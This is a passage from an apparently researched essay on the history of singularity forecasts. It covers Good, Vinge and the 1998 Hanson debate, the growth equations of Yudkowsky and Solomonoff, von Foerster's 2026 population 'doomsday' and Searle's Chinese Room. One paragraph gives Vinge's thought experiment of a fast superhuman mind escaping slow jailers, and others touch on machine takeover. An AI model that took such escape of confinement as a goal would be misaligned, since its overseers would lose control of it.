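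Good estimated that simulating a whole brain would cost about $100 billion, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. Another writer had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". He was not sure whether the value would be positive or negative, since the machine might make the human race redundant. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a keynes for the project, and thought that even this might be hard to raise without building the machine first.

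He presented his date as an opinion, saying it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. Nobody did, but people continued to take the mechanism seriously. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes a 2023 OpenAI document on assessing dangerous models, which warns of a system that improves itself and so becomes better at making improvements.

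### Vinge's argument of 1993

Vinge quoted Good's argument and thought it captured the essence of the runaway but not its most disturbing consequences. In his view, a machine like Good's would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He also didn't require the first superhuman mind to be a machine. He listed four ways in which one might appear:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
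- A large computer network might wake up together with its users.
- People might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge saw the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since only one has to work. But as he noted, the first three of the four depend on better computer hardware, so they would stall if hardware stopped improving.

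Vinge suspected that linking people to computers, which he called intelligence amplification, would be much easier than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He thought someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and he considered the internet the fastest-moving project of this kind. He thought brain implants might come later, and that an implant carrying even 100 bits a second would help stroke patients. A link into the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second. He had hoped this route would be safer than AI, but he came to fear that it would create "a rather sinister elite".

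Vinge argued by analogy with evolution that a superhuman mind would change the pace of history. Animals can adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each design by letting real animals live or die. People can try out a plan in their heads first, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. If computers could run such trials at far higher speeds, he argued, progress would become much faster than the human pace, just as human progress had become much faster than that of animals.

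The analogy gives a good reason to expect faster progress, because thinkers who can test ideas internally need fewer slow trials in the physical world. It does not show how much faster progress would be. A simulation's accuracy is limited by the knowledge used to build it, and some of that knowledge has to come from experiments. Hanson also objected that computers had become enormously faster over the century, yet the rate of progress had not increased much.

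Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a humanlike mind that runs very fast. To show that even this would be hard to confine, he imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. A minute for the jailers is nearly two years for the prisoner, who would surely find a way out. "Strong superhumanity" is a difference in the quality of thought, which Vinge could describe only by comparing it to the gap between dogs and humans. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at a human insight.

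Vinge thought that strong superhumanity was the better guide to life after the Singularity, but it is harder to forecast than weak superhumanity. Once somebody has built a humanlike mind, faster hardware is enough to produce the weak kind. No trend shows how close anyone is to producing the strong kind.

Vinge therefore took his window of 2005 to 2030 from the hardware trend. Because he named calendar years, his forecast could be proved wrong after 2030. This avoided what he called a "relative-time ambiguity", in which someone can predict an event "thirty years from now" every year and never be proved wrong.

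Vinge also described signs that the Singularity was approaching. An ever smaller elite would do the truly productive work, and the old predictions of mass technological unemployment would finally come true. Other artists would run into the difficulty science-fiction writers already had. Vinge had heard comic-book writers worry about how to create spectacular effects once everyday technology could produce anything visible. The event itself would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it. He imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been catatonic and that they had only been adjusting some parameters.

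### When Vinge thought it would not happen

Vinge could imagine the forecast failing if the brain was far more powerful than most people believed. In 1993 he gave another possible reason, which was that critics such as the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose might be right that machines could not have minds. In either case people would own very powerful computers, but none would ever develop a mind. Vinge compared this outcome to the prediction in a 1969 book by the biologist Gunther Stent of a golden age that was also the end of progress.

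By 1998 Vinge was more worried about software. In his replies to a group of commentators that year, he wrote as an imaginary analyst in 2050 explaining why everyone should have known that no Singularity would come. The analyst cited "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which says that the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. Each thousandfold improvement in hardware would then add the same amount to what software can do, so exponential progress in hardware would produce only linear progress in software. In this scenario, large software projects would keep failing, and the Y2K bug would be remembered as only the first famous example. Vinge said he was not claiming that the principle was true, and he admitted that he had not defined "effectiveness".

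He did suggest how to tell which future was coming. If programmers went on treating software as a branch of engineering, in which behaviour is fully determined, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they began to use unpredictable, biological methods on very powerful hardware, the Singularity was probably on its way, and in ten or fifteen years the best descriptions of the most powerful systems might come from biology. He thought people would accept some unpredictability even when lives depended on it, because they had long trusted dogs. Another sign would be that the best research groups were no longer short of scientists and engineers.

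That September, in a message included in the selection by Finney and colleagues, Vinge ranked the outcomes by likelihood. He called betting "really foolish now" and gave the time of his estimate to the second. He ranked a very hard takeoff among many small processors spread through a network as most likely. (A hard takeoff is a transition to superintelligence that takes hours to months, while a soft one takes years to decades.) His second most likely outcome was no Singularity, because programmers would never learn to manage complexity. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", a gentle scenario in which people and their machines grow into a single global organism.

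Vinge gave no percentages, but he ranked the most abrupt change as the most likely outcome and no Singularity at all as the second, ahead of the gradual routes. His dates of 2005 to 2030 are therefore best read as when the Singularity would happen if it happened at all. In 1993 he had written that the Singularity would happen if it could, leaving open whether it was possible.

### How a formula reaches infinity

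Vinge's argument contains no equations. Yudkowsky's *Staring Into the Singularity* (1996) has a simple numerical version, which Hanson called the closest he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. Suppose that computer speed doubles every two years while people do the research, and that computers as able as people then take over. The first doubling still takes two years. The new researchers now think twice as fast, so they fit the next two years' work into one calendar year. Each later interval is again half the one before, which makes the growth hyperbolic:

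2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

In the version that Hanson quoted, computers reach human equivalence around 2035, so infinite speed would arrive around 2039.

Infinity arrives only if the intervals shrink fast enough. Intervals of 2, 1, ⅔, ½ and ⅖ years, where the *n*th is 2/*n*, shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so infinity never arrives. Yudkowsky's intervals do shrink fast enough, because he assumed that every doubling takes the same amount of work. In each row of the next table, every doubling instead takes *m* times as much work as the one before.

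| *m* | Length of the first four doublings, in years | Infinite speed after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Yudkowsky's series) | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | 8 years |
| 1.9 | 2, 1.9, 1.81, 1.71 | 40 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | never |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | never |

At *m* = 2, the problems get harder exactly as fast as the researchers speed up, and growth is exponential. Above 2, growth is slower than exponential. Speed *x* follows *x*′ = *kx*^*p*, where *p* = 2 − log₂*m*, so the dividing line at *m* = 2 corresponds to an exponent of 1 in Moravec's equations. The argument therefore depends on how quickly research gets harder compared with how quickly the researchers improve.

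The series also assumes that manufacturing speeds up as much as thinking does. By the twentieth doubling, the researchers have two minutes to design, build and switch on the next generation of computers. If manufacturing always takes a month, the doubling time can never fall below a month. Computers would still become about 4,000 times faster every year, but the growth would be exponential and would never reach infinity. Yudkowsky relied on Drexler's nanotechnology to remove this limit.

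When Hanson criticized the series in the 1998 debate, Yudkowsky replied that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible situation. He considered it pessimistic because it ignored nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He later wrote that the kind of Singularity he worked on had "little to do with Moore's Law".

### Solomonoff's model

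The philosopher David Chalmers (2016) credits this "speed explosion" to an earlier writer, Ray Solomonoff. Solomonoff attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name, and in 1960 he invented algorithmic probability, a general theory of prediction (Grace Solomonoff, 2026, *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*). His model treats the number of researchers and the price of computing separately, so it shows more clearly how they affect each other.

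Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from the moment when artificial computer scientists match the human ones in total ability. Let *c* be the size of the research community, with machines included, and *x* the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. *R* is the amount spent each year on new artificial researchers, in units of what it would cost at the starting price to duplicate the whole human community. Then:

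*c*′ = *Rx*

(ln *x*)′ = *Ac*, with *A* = (ln 2)/4

The first equation means that the community grows faster when computing is cheap. The second means that computing gets cheaper faster when the community is large. With the original community, computing power per dollar doubles every four years, and with twice as many researchers it doubles every two. Together the equations give:

*c*′ = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

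The squared term makes the community infinite on a finite date for any positive *R*. Solomonoff calculated that this takes 4.6 years if *R* is 1, 11.1 years if it is 0.1, and 21.5 years if it is 0.01. Cutting spending a hundredfold, from 1 to 0.01, delays the date by only about 17 years.

To turn this into a calendar date, he guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion. At the rate of improvement he assumed, the price would fall to $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would make *R* equal to 0.1 and put infinity at about 2036.

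Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mean that the equations have broken down. He thought the weak point was the assumption that computing costs would keep falling, since past falls had depended on one radically new technology after another. For technologies not yet discovered, there was "only a faith based on performance of the past". He predicted only that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. The world might then have to absorb in one year as many inventions as it had seen in the past century, from relativity and aeroplanes to lasers and computers.

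Even this more modest forecast depends on the last months before the equations reach infinity. With *R* at 0.1, the community is only ten times its original size 14 months before infinity and a hundred times six weeks before, when the price of computing is halving every two weeks. Someone who trusts his equations only until a year before infinity can expect roughly a tenfold gain, which would still be remarkable but is far short of a century of invention in a year.

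Solomonoff's date also depended on when researchers would discover the general theory of problem solving that the machines needed. He thought this might take from 1 to 50 years, most likely between 2 and 25. The explosion takes 11 years in his model, so most of the uncertainty about when it happens comes from the research needed to start it.

Both models depend on the assumption that researchers keep getting results as easily as before. In Solomonoff's model, *A* stays constant, so each researcher adds the same percentage to computing power per dollar. He suspected that this was too cautious. Two scientists working separately do about twice as much as one, but the parts of a large machine could share their thoughts in full detail, so doubling the machine might more than double its output. Yudkowsky returned to the question in his later report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, under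 the name "cognitive reinvestment".

Chess gives some evidence on the other side. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy charted the Elo ratings of chess programs. On the Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means that a player should win 64 percent of the time. Ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and the performance of the algorithms both grew exponentially. Murphy's Counterpoint predicts this pattern. But the Elo scale is logarithmic, and every extra 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8. Measured by those odds, chess programs improved exponentially too. Whether the returns diminish therefore depends on the unit, and chess ratings don't measure how much a better mind adds to computer research, which both models depend on.

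### Dating an event at the edge of prediction

Vinge used the word "singularity" by analogy with general relativity, to mean a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary. He did not expect anything to become infinite, and in his 1998 replies he called that implication probably the word's greatest weakness. He reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that progress after that would be "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past.

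Only the first claim needs a date, so Vinge could give one without claiming to know what would follow. But the hardware trend gave him a date for only one of the conditions for the event, and he had no similar trend for software.

Yudkowsky, a programmer, tried to forecast the Singularity without extrapolating from curves. He wrote in 1998 that with the computing power of one human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could build a mind of greater than human scientific ability within five years. The Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He thought that much less computing power, that of a large part of the existing internet, would be enough to do it in ten years. He explained that he believed in the Singularity "because I, personally, think I can do it". His forecast at least tied the date to the research that would cause the event, but his evidence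 was his own confidence in a project that nobody had started.

Vinge was drawn to Yudkowsky's optimism but distrusted it. Yudkowsky had argued that the Singularity was good and almost inevitable, and Vinge noted that many successful ideologies had made the same two claims, whether or not they were true.

Vinge's expectation of a very fast takeoff is harder to reconcile with his view that the period after superhuman minds appear is unknowable, since the takeoff would happen in that period. He based his expectation mostly on analogy with past progress. The more seriously one takes the unknowability, the less reason there is to be sure that the change would take days rather than decades.

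Hal Finney suggested that the future might be only partly unknowable. A butterfly understands nothing about people, but it avoids large animals, which is enough to keep it away from people who might catch it. Humans might likewise foresee a few simple facts about minds far beyond their own. Vinge still leaned towards the stronger view, but he said he had found a more level-headed one increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years. A superhuman might be much like a person with extraordinarily good intuition, whose conscious mind was no deeper than a human's but drew on vastly more unconscious work. The more the new minds resemble people in this way, the easier it is to defend a forecast of how fast they would change the world, but the weaker the case for calling their arrival a break in history.

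## The view that growth would continue without a break, or level off

Some careful readers of Vinge expected superhuman machines but saw no reason to expect a break in history. They thought progress would speed up, but that people could still live through it and partly foresee it. Other writers thought that all growth eventually slows, including that of technology.

### The 1998 discussion

Robin Hanson brought many of the first group together in 1998. He explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the Singularity usually wandered too much to test anything, so he asked people to criticize Vinge's version of it. He drew up a list of 34 people, including himself, and 13 of them wrote comments. *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (Hanson, 1998) limited each comment to 1,500 words. Vinge replied to all 13, and for two weeks in September anyone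 could join a debate on the Extropians' email list.

The commentators were Gregory Benford, David Brin, Damien Broderick, Nick Bostrom, Alexander Chislenko, Hanson, Peter McCluskey, Max More, Michael Nielsen, Mitchell Porter, Anders Sandberg, Damien Sullivan and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Benford, Brin and Broderick wrote science fiction, Nielsen worked on quantum computing, and most of the others were regulars in Extropian circles.

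The 21 who sent no comment included most of the famous names, including I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky, Hans Moravec and Eric Drexler; the physicists Freeman Dyson and Frank Tipler; the neurobiologist William Calvin; and the economists Brad De Long and Hal Varian. Gunther Stent, who had predicted the end of progress, did not comment either. Hal Finney skipped the written round but joined the open debate. Hanson does not say why the others stayed away. Whatever their reasons, no senior AI researcher examined the claims about machines, and Hanson was almost alone in examining the claims about growth as an economist would.

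The group also accepted more of Vinge's argument than most audiences did. He remarked that people usually doubted whether machines could ever equal human minds, whereas these critics mostly objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

### Hanson's case for steady growth

Hanson accepted that new kinds of minds, including uploads (people copied into computers), would probably appear within a century and might bring spurts of growth. He disagreed with Vinge about timing, which was the radical part of Vinge's claim and therefore the part that needed an argument. Hanson wrote that most thoughtful people would admit that superhuman minds might transform the world beyond recognition at some point in the next billion years. Vinge expected this transformation to start within a few decades and take a few years.

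Hanson's first objection was that easy improvements run out. In the runaway argument, an engineer makes itself 1 percent smarter, then does so again more quickly, as if the task never got harder. But schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and extra years of schooling eventually add less. Factory workers improve more and more slowly with practice. Average IQ scores had risen at a steady pace for a century. Computers had made engineers effectively much smarter for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because their design tasks had also become harder. In Yudkowsky's numerical version of the runaway, this means that each doubling of computer speed takes about twice as much work as the last, which is just enough to keep growth exponential.

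The evidence from computing is less clear than Hanson made it sound. By Moravec's and Kurzweil's figures, the computing power a dollar could buy had been doubling in less and less time. Measuring components on a chip and measuring the price of computing lead to different conclusions about whether better tools had accelerated progress.

Hanson also argued that a one-time gain in speed produces a one-time jump in output. If everyone could suddenly calculate twice as fast, some goods would become cheaper to make, and world output would rise and then grow at the old rate. He put the combined growth of population and consumption per person at 3.4 percent a year. At that rate, even a sudden doubling of all output would only put the economy about 20 years ahead. This is right about a single jump, but a jump every year amounts to a higher growth rate, so the argument has less force if machines keep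 getting faster.

Earlier that year, Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, had explained why even a marvellous technology might do little for growth. Producing almost anything takes many inputs, and whichever improves most slowly becomes a bottleneck. If generating electricity cost nothing, for example, consumers would save little at first, because most of what they pay is for delivery. Investors also race to start a project as soon as it promises an ordinary return, without waiting for technology to make the return spectacular, and the race uses up most of the extra profit. To speed up the whole economy, a technology has to raise the return on the worst investment that anyone still makes, which means improving nearly every kind of capital at once. Hanson thought no technology had yet done this.

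His model nevertheless allowed for explosive growth. Let *g* be the yearly growth of consumption per person and *n* the growth of population. Hanson assumed that people value things about 3 percent less for each year they have to wait, and that people who expect to be richer later need a better return before they will save. The rate of return is then 3% + *g*. He used these quantities to work out how much of its capacity the economy was devoting to growth, after allowing for the benefits of investment that go to people other than the investor. This share equals total growth divided by the rate of return:

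share = (*g* + *n*) / (3% + *g*)

For 1995, with *g* at 2 percent and *n* at 1.4 percent, the share is 68 percent. Hanson's estimates for earlier dates were 13 percent in 1750, 34 percent in 1825 and 50 percent in 1905. A straight line through them reaches 100 percent around 2150.

As long as population grows by less than 3 percent a year, the share can reach 100 percent only if *g* is infinite. With population growth fixed at 1.4 percent, consumption per person grows by 13 percent a year when the share is 90 percent, by 29 percent at 95 percent, and by 157 percent at 99 percent. Hanson, Vinge's leading critic, therefore also had a singularity in his equations, more than a century later than Vinge's. He called this outcome possible but not obvious. His trend rested on four dates, and he described the growth figure for 1750 as very crude. The share could also approach 100 percent ever more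 slowly without reaching it.

Ten years later Hanson was more open to an abrupt change. In an article quoted by Econlib (2008), he considered what would happen if the economy went through another transition like the last two, the second of which was the Industrial Revolution. World output, which was doubling about every 15 years, would then double every week to month. (He expected growth to become 60 to 250 times faster, which actually gives a doubling time of three weeks to three months.) He based this on the history of economic growth, without assuming that smarter minds improve themselves ever faster.

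### A surge instead of a Singularity

Max More was sure that human-level AI would arrive, but he doubted that superintelligence would follow almost automatically, or that the world would then change within weeks. He argued that a mind that thought like a person but faster would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and its imagination would be as limited as a person's. He also pointed out that the world already had billions of minds of human ability, and cognitive scientists had not yet found a way to make them smarter.

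That last comparison is weaker than the rest of his case, because a programmer can inspect and copy a program, but scientists cannot open up a living brain and rewrite it. But More recognized that while a few fast thinkers would make little difference, millions working together would bring "impressively swift improvements". If an artificial mind is software, making millions of copies depends mostly on the price of computers.

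More's other argument was that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people and companies that moved at their own speed. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganize their work. He expected the same delay with superintelligence, and summed up his forecast as "a Surge, not a Singularity".

Benford made a similar point in a physicist's terms. He wrote that any singularity can be made non-singular by adding a simple resistive term, and that the real world always has one. For example, a quantity that grows as *x*′ = *gx*² reaches infinity on a definite date. With a small drag term, so that *x*′ = *gx*² − *hx*³, it levels off at *g*/*h* instead. If *h* is tiny, the ceiling is very high, and the growth on the way up looks much the same as before. Vinge disagreed only with Benford's further claim that anyone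 who went through the Singularity would still depend on the people left behind. He thought those who went through would probably soon build their own infrastructure.

Damien Sullivan thought much of what people expected from superhuman minds had already happened. No one person fully understood the Boeing 747, yet companies designed and built it. Language, money and contracts already linked human minds into organizations that could solve problems too large for any one member. Connecting brains directly might transform individual lives, but he expected it to make those organizations more efficient without changing how they basically worked.

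### The dispute over timing

In the open debate, Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress accelerates as the processors doing the thinking get faster. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that faster computers had so far made little difference to economic growth.

In his reply, included in the selected messages by Finney and colleagues, Finney thought that many things affect progress, and that computers might have been too small a part of the world's thinking to matter. If computing power kept growing, it would overtake the total power of all human brains within a few decades and later exceed it thousands or millions of times over. If computers had problem-solving methods as good as people's, they might increase the world's ability to solve problems by a similar factor. They could also run simulations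 far larger and more detailed than anyone could hold in mind.

Hanson answered that even if all this was true, the economy would perhaps double every two years, and he was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. This was a large concession, because doubling every two years means growing by 41 percent a year, about twelve times the rate in Hanson's own figures.

Finney also imagined "social shear", in which new ideas would leave the laboratories much faster than society could absorb them, with some people racing ahead, some hanging back, and others trying to hold everything together. Hanson saw nothing new in this, because there had always been more ideas than anyone could put to use, and the speed at which people could absorb change had long limited growth.

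Hanson then tested Yudkowsky's series against history. If more thinking about computers made them improve proportionally faster, then doubling the number of computer researchers next year should halve the time computers take to double in speed, and he did not think anyone expected that. Sullivan pointed out that engineers already needed the current generation of chips to design the next, so the feedback loop was already running, and he saw no reason why it should become explosive instead of staying exponential. Past exponential growth is good evidence about a loop that includes people but weaker evidence about one without them, because the people were thinking no faster than before and may have held it back.

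Vinge had defended a fast transition by comparing it with the step from animals to humans, and he now added a list of possible outcomes, with a very hard takeoff at the top. Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle." He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge just meant that big changes would follow superhuman minds, and that Vinge would not elaborate on or defend his opinions about when these changes would come and how fast. He made the same complaint about Drexler, who had written extensively about nanotechnology but, as far as Hanson knew, had never publicly defended his private views on how soon it would come.

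The complaint was fair about the speed of the transition, which Vinge supported only with his analogy, and none of the selected messages supplied the missing calculation. It was less fair about when superhuman minds would arrive, because he had at least based that date on the hardware trend.

### How much people could foresee

A break in history could also mean a point beyond which nobody can foresee events, and several commentators denied that there would be one. Hanson argued that goldfish don't understand people because goldfish can't think abstractly at all. Since humans can think abstractly and already had sciences of the mind, he expected them to understand a good deal about more capable minds. He thought the future would get gradually harder to foresee the further ahead people looked, as it always had.

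Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would send out colonists in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, economics would explain part of their behaviour. He also thought that a superintelligence would keep the values its makers gave it, unless they made a serious mistake. The future would then settle onto one of a small number of "tracks", each ending with matter arranged to produce as much as possible of whatever the makers valued. Someone who knew those values could predict the track without being able to imagine life at the end of it. This prediction depends on the assumption that engineers can give a machine the values they intend.

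Nielsen considered an event predictable if some outcomes were more likely than others. Nobody was certain before the 1996 election that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was reasonable to think it very likely. Physics also rules some things out for any mind, however intelligent. Nielsen's best example was a 1982 theorem showing that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Its proof used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, so people could have discovered this limit on future technology half a century earlier. He thought many more such limits remained to be found.

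Nielsen also questioned whether superintelligent machines would take over. Humans and bacteria could both be called the dominant species on Earth, because they mostly don't compete for the same things. Vinge liked the comparison and accepted that even a superintelligence would find some goals unattainable. But physical limits are little help in predicting politics or economics after the Singularity, and Nielsen was not sure anyone could say much about those.

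### Whether every curve bends

Alexander Chislenko doubted the graphs themselves. He wrote that people had first worried about population, which for a time followed a hyperbolic "law". When its growth slowed, they plotted energy use, and when that slowed too, they looked to expansion into space and then to computer memory and speed. He thought people naturally always pay most attention to whichever quantity is about to peak, because it is the most exciting trend of the day. He recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. He also argued that more computing power would not guarantee progress. If computers could already imitate a small insect, a million times more speed and memory might just produce "a lot of very fast insects".

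Vinge admitted there was truth in this, but he thought computing deserved more attention than the earlier favourites because it had a plausible connection to superhuman intelligence. Chislenko's rule is a useful warning against trusting a trend because everyone is talking about it, but it doesn't predict when the trend will end.

Stent had made the general case for an end to progress in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969). He thought that many sciences have a limited subject and can be more or less finished, and that security and affluence weaken the ambition that drives discovery. He took the dizzying speed of progress as a sign that the end was near, since nothing could continue at that pace for long. Vinge thought people would get a golden age like Stent's if they developed nanotechnology without superintelligence. Their tools and design problems would become too complicated for them,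 and progress would level off. He found the prospect of "10000 years of legacy software" almost as intimidating as the Singularity.

Two later writers tried to show that growth had already begun to level off. In 2002 Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, collected thirteen lists of the most important turning points since the Big Bang and measured how quickly they followed one another. He fitted both an exponential curve and an S-curve to the data and preferred the S-curve, which implied that change had already reached its fastest rate and would slow from then on. In 2005 Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, divided the number of important innovations in each period by the world's population. He found that the rate per person had peaked in 1873, and estimated that technology was already about 85 percent of the way to its limit.

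Kurzweil's general answer to S-curves was that a new technology takes over as each old one levels off. He also rejected Huebner's data, arguing that an arbitrary list of some 7,000 events does not measure innovation. The objection is reasonable, but it also applies to his own evidence. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he used Modis's turning points to argue that progress was still accelerating, and historians had chosen those events by judgement too. Modis read the same data as the middle of an S-curve, which is hard to tell apart from continued acceleration until growth has clearly slowed.

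Huebner's result also depends on dividing by population. There were about five times as many people in 2005 as in 1873, so the world could have produced several times as many innovations a year while the number per person fell. Such a fall would support Hanson's view that discoveries get harder to make, but would not show that overall progress was slowing.

### The population singularity of 13 November 2026

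Chislenko's first example was world population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of population growth and calculated when the curve would reach infinity. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois, and the other two were his students. They published the paper in *Science* as "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026".

They started from the equation *N*′ = *aN*, where *N* is the population and *a* is births minus deaths per person per year. If *a* is constant, growth is exponential. Biologists usually assume that *a* falls as a population becomes crowded, which gives an S-curve, and fruit flies in milk bottles do follow one. Von Foerster and his students thought that people were different because they can communicate. A larger population can form larger "coalitions" against nature, so *a* might rise with *N*:

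*N*′ = *a*₀*N*^(1 + 1/*k*), which gives *N* = *K*/(*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*

They fitted the three constants *K*, *k* and *t*₀ to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained:

*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

Since the exponent is almost 1, the population doubles in about half the time left. In 1960, with 67 years to go, the next doubling would take about 34 years, the one after that about 17, and so on.

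The date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite. He wanted to draw attention to population growth, and his paper called for a "peoplo-stat", a way of holding the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time.

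The curve still fit the 24 estimates closely, missing them by only about 7 percent on average. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years using the figures available in his day, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. The table compares the formula's results with the actual population, mostly using milestones from Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

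| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2022 | 42 | 8 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

For three decades after the paper appeared, the world had more people than the formula predicted. In an article published by SciTechDaily as *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern dates the formula's failure to about 1993, when population began to fall behind the prediction. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, puts population still ahead in 1994. Actual and predicted population were nearly equal around that time, so the exact year depends on small differences between population estimates.

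The growth rate had peaked much earlier, in 1963, at just over 2 percent a year, and fell below 1 percent by 2020, according to Ortiz-Ospina (2026) in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. The formula required only 1.6 percent in 1963, so the population was growing faster than the formula predicted. By 1977 the required rate had risen to 2 percent and was still climbing, while actual growth was already below that and falling. The lead built up in the 1960s hid the change for another decade and a half, so anyone who watched only the total would have thought the forecast was doing well thirty years after the growth rate began to fall.

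On the day itself, the population was about 8.33 billion. That figure is extrapolated from the United Nations projection of 8.30 billion for 1 July and growth of 0.83 percent a year, as given in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure for July, 8.2 billion. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly.

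Demographers had attacked the forecast at once. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) quotes a report in *Science* on their objections, one of which was that a population can't double in less than the nine months it takes to produce a baby. This is a sound reason to reject an infinite population, but it doesn't help to predict when growth would depart from the formula, because the formula's doubling time falls below nine months only in 2025, when it puts the population at about 120 billion. In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", but it stayed fairly accurate for another thirty years.

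Population growth slowed because people had fewer children, not because of famine or overcrowding. Dean Spears, an economic demographer, told Popular Science that population had grown quickly because better sanitation, nutrition and knowledge of germs kept more children alive. Death rates can fall only so far, and once most children survive, parents tend to have fewer of them. Women's education, paid work and contraception lowered birth rates further. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, roughly the cut the paper asked for, and it fell without a worldwide peoplo-stat.

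This history shows that a curve can fit well for a long time and still fail as a forecast. Von Foerster had two thousand years of data and a plausible mechanism, and population growth peaked three years after he published. But his failure does not show that every feedback loop must fail in the same way. Scott Alexander, in an essay released on the SSC Podcast (2019), describes the episode as a singularity that was cancelled. More people had produced more ideas, and more ideas had fed more people, until prosperity stopped leading to larger families. Machines that could do research might restart the loop, because their owners could spend the profits from new ideas on more machines.

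## The view that faster computers would not amount to minds

Vinge's critics in 1998 mostly accepted that machines could match human minds. Outside their circle, critics raised two objections to the forecasts, which people often confused. Some philosophers argued that a computer could never understand anything, however well it performed. Some computer scientists thought intelligent machines were possible but that nobody yet knew how to program one, so nobody could predict a date from the falling price of hardware.

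### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle reviewed Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books in April 1999, under the title "I Married a Computer". Kurzweil had predicted that computers would convince people that the machines were conscious. Searle answered with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment he had been using for about twenty years. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to put together other characters and pass them back. His answers are so good that the people outside think he knows the language, but to him the characters are meaningless shapes. Searle argued that a computer, like the man, handles symbols according to rules (syntax) and has no way to get from there to what they mean (semantics).

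Searle also accused Kurzweil of confusing a simulation with the real thing. A computer simulation of a stomach can't digest a pizza, and Searle saw no more reason to expect a simulated brain to be conscious.

Kurzweil replied in a letter to the magazine that May. He wrote that the man in the room is only the central processor, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make. In the same way, Kurzweil understood English although none of his neurons did. He said the "functionally equivalent re-creation" of the brain he was predicting was more like an artificial stomach, which could digest a pizza, than a simulated one. Doctors could already replace the functions of small parts of the brain in people with deafness or Parkinson's disease. In a longer reply, which Amara Angelica excerpted in a 2001 email, he argued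 that Searle's reasoning would also imply that human brains understand nothing.

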